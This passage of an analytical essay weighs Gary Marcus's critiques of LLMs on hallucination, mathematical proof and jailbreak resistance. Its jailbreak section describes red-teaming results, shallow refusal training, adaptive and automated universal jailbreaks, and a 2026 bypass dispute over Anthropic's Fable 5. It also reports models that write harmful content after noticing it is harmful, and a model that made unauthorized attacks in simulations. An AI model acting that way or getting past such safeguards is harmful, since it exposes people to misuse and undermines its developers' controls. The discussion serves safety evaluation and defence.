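The shortest solution for n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight. If Claude had only been making independent slips, an 80% success rate with seven discs would imply about 64% with eight. Its score was near zero, so accumulated slips can't explain the drop. This fits Marcus's view that neural networks fail on problems unlike those they were trained on. The researchers also found that giving a model the solution procedure did not help. However, readers commenting on Marcus's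 piece reported that other models had solved the puzzle with eight and nine discs.

### Hallucination

Marcus calls hallucinations "absolutely core to how LLMs work". He argues that they can't be a bug in one product because ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral, Llama and Grok all produce them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them OpenAI researchers, agree in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the cause lies in how developers build these models. But they blame the training and the tests, and think developers can fix the problem.

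"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with the base model, which has been trained to predict text but has not yet been through RLHF. Models rarely make spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out a birthday they haven't learned, since birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays, even if every document it learned from was correct.

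Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the scoring rule in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a guess gains points on average only when it has more than a 90% chance of being right.

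OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model hallucinated about a third as often. It also got slightly fewer questions right, so the drop came from declining to answer more often. When it did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time. Both models date from 2025, so these rates do not show how often models from late 2026 hallucinate.

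To show that hallucination is avoidable, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says it doesn't know. Marcus could fairly object that this is conventional software. But their analysis doesn't depend on next-word prediction or any particular kind of neural network, so a new architecture that learned to match the statistical distribution of the same text would have the same problem.

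*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result from 2024. Xu and colleagues proved that every LLM must hallucinate on some inputs. They count any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, presumably including "I don't know", so their result need not conflict with what Kalai and colleagues found. The proof covers computable models in general, so it would also apply to a hybrid running on an ordinary computer.

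Kalai and colleagues also partly support Marcus's argument about patching. RLHF has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories. But before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy, and afterwards it matched less closely. Training that removes some false statements can therefore make it harder to tell when the model is unsure.

### Proofs, checkers and open-ended work

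In August 2023, Arkoudas used 21 problems in *GPT-4 Can't Reason* to argue that there was good reason to doubt that GPT-4 could reason. That October, Marcus wrote in *Math is hard* that LLMs don't truly understand multiplication, however much data developers train them on. He pointed out that 70% accuracy, which would be great for basketball free throws, is terrible for multiplication.

These have aged badly as judgements of what LLMs would be able to do. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison 2026). In May an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine, some 10,000 OpenAI agents proved in September that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". OpenAI published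 a version of that proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) notes that several other recent AI proofs also came with Lean versions.

These proofs are better evidence of ability than of reliability, because a checker discards the failed attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus made a similar complaint about the Erdős result, saying that nobody outside OpenAI knew how many attempts had failed.

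Giving a model a fixed list of unpublished problems and counting every failure would be a better way to measure reliability. The list would have to be long, because a model that got 49 out of 50 right could still have a true error rate as high as about 11%.

Lean applies explicit rules, so Marcus can fairly count the checked proofs as a success for the hybrid systems he recommends. An obvious reply is that Lean only checks whether a proof is valid, and the language model has to find it. The Erdős result strengthens this reply. In an email that Marcus published, the computer scientist Cal Newport noted that the model had worked without the elaborate supporting software of earlier systems, and that mathematicians had then extracted the counterexample from its long written reasoning. A checker lets people trust a proof without working through it, but it doesn't explain how a system that supposedly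 only associates words found one.

Direct comparisons are better evidence for hybrids. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a Tufts University experiment with a robot version of the Tower of Hanoi. A neural network joined to a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. The hybrid succeeded 78% of the time with four blocks, which it had not seen before, while the neural models never did. However, the researchers had built the hybrid for that kind of task, and Marcus acknowledges that building a general-purpose one would be a different problem.

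He also counts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as a hybrid. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he points to a 3,167-line component made of ordinary pattern-matching code. If one such component is enough to make a system a hybrid, hybrids are already common. By his own account, Claude Code "still makes plenty of mistakes".

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A developer can run a program thousands of times during training and reward the model only when it works. Nobody can do that with advice on whether to settle a lawsuit, because a mistake may not come to light for years, if ever. An agent might well reach 99.9% accuracy per step where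 software can test each step, but on open-ended work it would be difficult even to measure its accuracy.

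## Whether safeguards become harder to break

Jailbreaks are a hard test of Marcus's June 2025 complaint that Claude's failure to follow its instructions "is not getting better", because rare failures matter more when someone is searching for them. Later measurements show that the best-defended models have improved most on requests about biological weapons, his own example, although testers still broke the safeguards of every model they tried.

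### How deep refusal training goes

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence for Marcus's low opinion of refusal training. It compared two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, before and after safety training. The training had mostly changed the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer. The safety-trained Llama began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version without safety training begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

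A model can look safe in tests by learning little more than to open with a refusal. When an answer began without a refusal, the safety-trained models went on to give harmful content more than half the time.

This happens because in RLHF the developer scores answers that the model itself writes. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never writes half of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for continuing one. Human-written examples have the same gap, because nobody naturally writes an answer that starts to help and then refuses. Qi and colleagues added such examples to the training data, and the model often resisted common attacks better. This patch addressed a shared cause of many failures, which Marcus says patches don't do.

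Across three models, a later method described in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard preference training. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of ordinary safety training has usually faded.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined models' internal states as they wrote harmful answers. Signs that the answer was harmful became clearer as it went on. These signs were weak at the words the model was writing, but strong when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model could apparently recognise that its answer was harmful and keep writing anyway. Mythos 5 showed the same gap between recognising harm and acting on that recognition in the simulated attacks.

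The philosopher Raphaël Millière means something different by "shallow". Developers train LLMs to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), he argues that the most stubborn jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. He thinks an LLM follows whichever disposition the wording triggers most strongly, whereas a person can stop and weigh the two. He concedes that people also fall for manipulation, but usually because they are rushed or distracted or don't notice the conflict.

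Reasoning models should do better if Millière is right that LLMs lack deliberation. He found that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, sometimes noted a safety concern in its reasoning but supplied the harmful content anyway. He was more hopeful about deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's o1, which had this training, did better than the older GPT-4o on one test of strong jailbreaks but still failed to block 28% of them.

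Both models are old by now. Millière is also less pessimistic than Marcus. He agrees that current training treats symptoms, but thinks developers might teach LLMs to deliberate. Anthropic's training on principles attempts something similar.

### How long a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The institute's experts pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of prohibited requests. They found one for every system they tested. The answers they got were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

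But the time they needed varied greatly. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave further figures in a talk that month (Davies, 2025, in *State of Jailbreaks*).

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One system, different subjects | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
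| Recent systems from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The widely repeated claim that safeguards improved 40-fold comes from the first row, which compares one pair of systems on one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents it as an improvement between model generations. The second row shows why that is much too general. A model's safeguards might take hours to break with questions about pathogens but only minutes with a request about a neighbour's email account.

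Even for that one pair, the figure is rough. The ten-minute test used a publicly known attack, so it partly measures whether the developer had dealt with that weakness, while the seven-hour test required a new attack. But Davies said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress, so the comparison may understate how much the safeguards had improved. He still thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated opponents.

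Seven hours is also the time it takes to find a jailbreak, and someone only has to find it once. Anyone who learns of it can then use it until the developer finds out. A developer can't patch a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the network) are already on other people's computers, and those people can remove its refusals cheaply.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The more capable models were slightly more resistant, but test scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to the money and effort that companies put into extra training and separate classifiers.

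This partly supports Marcus, because it suggests that making LLMs bigger and more capable won't by itself make them obey. But it also shows that targeted work can strengthen safeguards. His 2025 sentence was wrong about some products, at least for biological misuse. It may still be partly right about the models inside them, because a classifier can make a product harder to break without improving the model's understanding of its instructions.

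Models can also break their instructions when no one is attacking them, and the record on this is mixed. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

The jailbreak figures from 2026 don't simply continue the earlier trend. The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious hacking requests to GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the testers from checking the final version. *GPT-5.6*, the safety document OpenAI published with its next model, reports more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one chip. According to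 the security company Penligent's account of the same document, the institute still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the reported attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

Hacking is probably harder to guard against than biology, because defenders make many of the same requests as attackers. Six hours for hacking is therefore not a step back from seven hours for biology. Several hours could even be progress if other subjects typically took ten minutes in 2025, but nobody has published matching tests that would show whether it is.

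Hours of human effort are becoming a worse measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cost in money may be a more useful measure. *AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports spending about $58 per universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on requests about hacking and weapons, such as biological or chemical weapons. Costs across the leading models differed by more than a hundredfold, so if Grok was the cheapest to break, the best-defended model cost at least $5,800. A criminal group could easily afford that, though it is a lot for a curious user.

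### Layers and their costs

Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

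Developers therefore combine several defences. Suppose refusal training, a classifier on requests and a classifier on answers each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. But if 1% of attacks are of a kind that gets past all three, the system misses at least ten times as many. In the worst case, all three miss the same attacks, and the system misses 10%, the same as one defence alone.

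Real layers probably fall somewhere in between. They are often neural networks trained on similar examples, so they may miss the same attacks, and an attacker looks for whatever gets past all of them. The UK AI Security Institute also points out that a capable model may understand messages that a weaker monitoring model can't follow. Developers have to test whether layers are independent, because adding more of them doesn't make them so.

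An attacker who can keep trying may get past a safeguard even if its miss rate is low. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. If the developer notices the blocked attempts and closes the account after ten, the chance falls to about 1%, although the attacker may open another account. Developers therefore also review past use for suspicious patterns.

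Classifiers also block some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A classifier with a wide margin might stop someone who asks how to get back into their own email account, because the request resembles one about getting into a neighbour's.

Even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of every million requests are harmful, a classifier that catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic passes it to the less capable Opus 4.8, which is better for the user than a flat refusal.

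### The Fable 5 dispute

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with the widest safety margin it had ever used for hacking-related requests. Mythos 5, which it made available only to trusted partners, was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Within days a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the demonstration had not bypassed its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026).

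A different report led the US government to impose export controls on both models on 12 June. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

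Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration cited national security as its reason, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them for attacks. The worry was reasonable in principle, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's hacking ability. If the bypass had unlocked that ability, waiting for a full investigation could have been dangerous.

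Anthropic's tests indicated that it had not. Weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only the safety margin, where the classifiers block routine defensive work as a precaution.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and said she was not being paid. She told The Atlantic that Fable 5 had been helping to find and fix bugs and was "working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In another passage on Willison's site, she argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

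Marcus also thought the government was asking for too much, but he blamed the technology. In *Trump asks the impossible of Anthropic*, he wrote that "Next-token predictors simply aren't built for safety" and that this was a problem with generative AI in general, not with Anthropic. He repeated a point he had made with Katie Conrad in January 2024, that guardrails always end up too restrictive or too permissive. He concluded that society could either curtail LLMs until someone finds a better technology or live with the consequences.

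The security expert Bruce Schneier also doubted that restricting one model would help. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026), he wrote that the problem was the general growth in AI capabilities, and that a real solution needed collective action that was not possible at the time.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

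The episode went much as Marcus had predicted in 2023 about patching. Someone found a bypass, and the developer blocked it and expected more. Anthropic says that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The 99% figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't measure how well the new classifier handles different ones. The fix also made the product worse for people who had done nothing wrong, which is the trade-off that Marcus and Conrad described.

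But a steady supply of jailbreaks would be only a nuisance if they gave attackers nothing new, and this one seems to have given them nothing new. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the public had been able to use the model for only three days before the suspension, which weakens this evidence.

### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the Amazon report justified a shutdown. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting one, and proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria:

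1. **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already offer.
2. **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
3. **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and how few attempts it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily someone could get hold of the technique.

The Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain, if Anthropic's tests are right, and probably low on breadth. It might score much higher on the other two, since it apparently took little skill, going by Moussouris's description, and the press was soon discussing it. The June proposal included no method for combining the scores. Capability gain should surely count most, because an easy, well-known jailbreak does little harm if it unlocks only what everyone already has.

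Under that criterion, however, the same jailbreak will earn a lower score as freely available models improve, even though it gives an attacker just as much help. A developer could then truthfully report that jailbreaks had become less severe while the total danger grew.

Anthropic also invited researchers to report possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 and promised government evaluators earlier access to new models. OpenAI later released GPT-5.6, whose safeguards testers had repeatedly broken before launch. The news site Forkast contrasted that release with the government's treatment of Fable 5. The cases differ because OpenAI had blocked the reported jailbreaks before release, while the Amazon report concerned a model already in public use. OpenAI also had a more modest goal than stopping every jailbreak. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *GPT-5.6*, it says its safeguards focus on "making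 malicious use at scale harder" while still allowing everyday security work.
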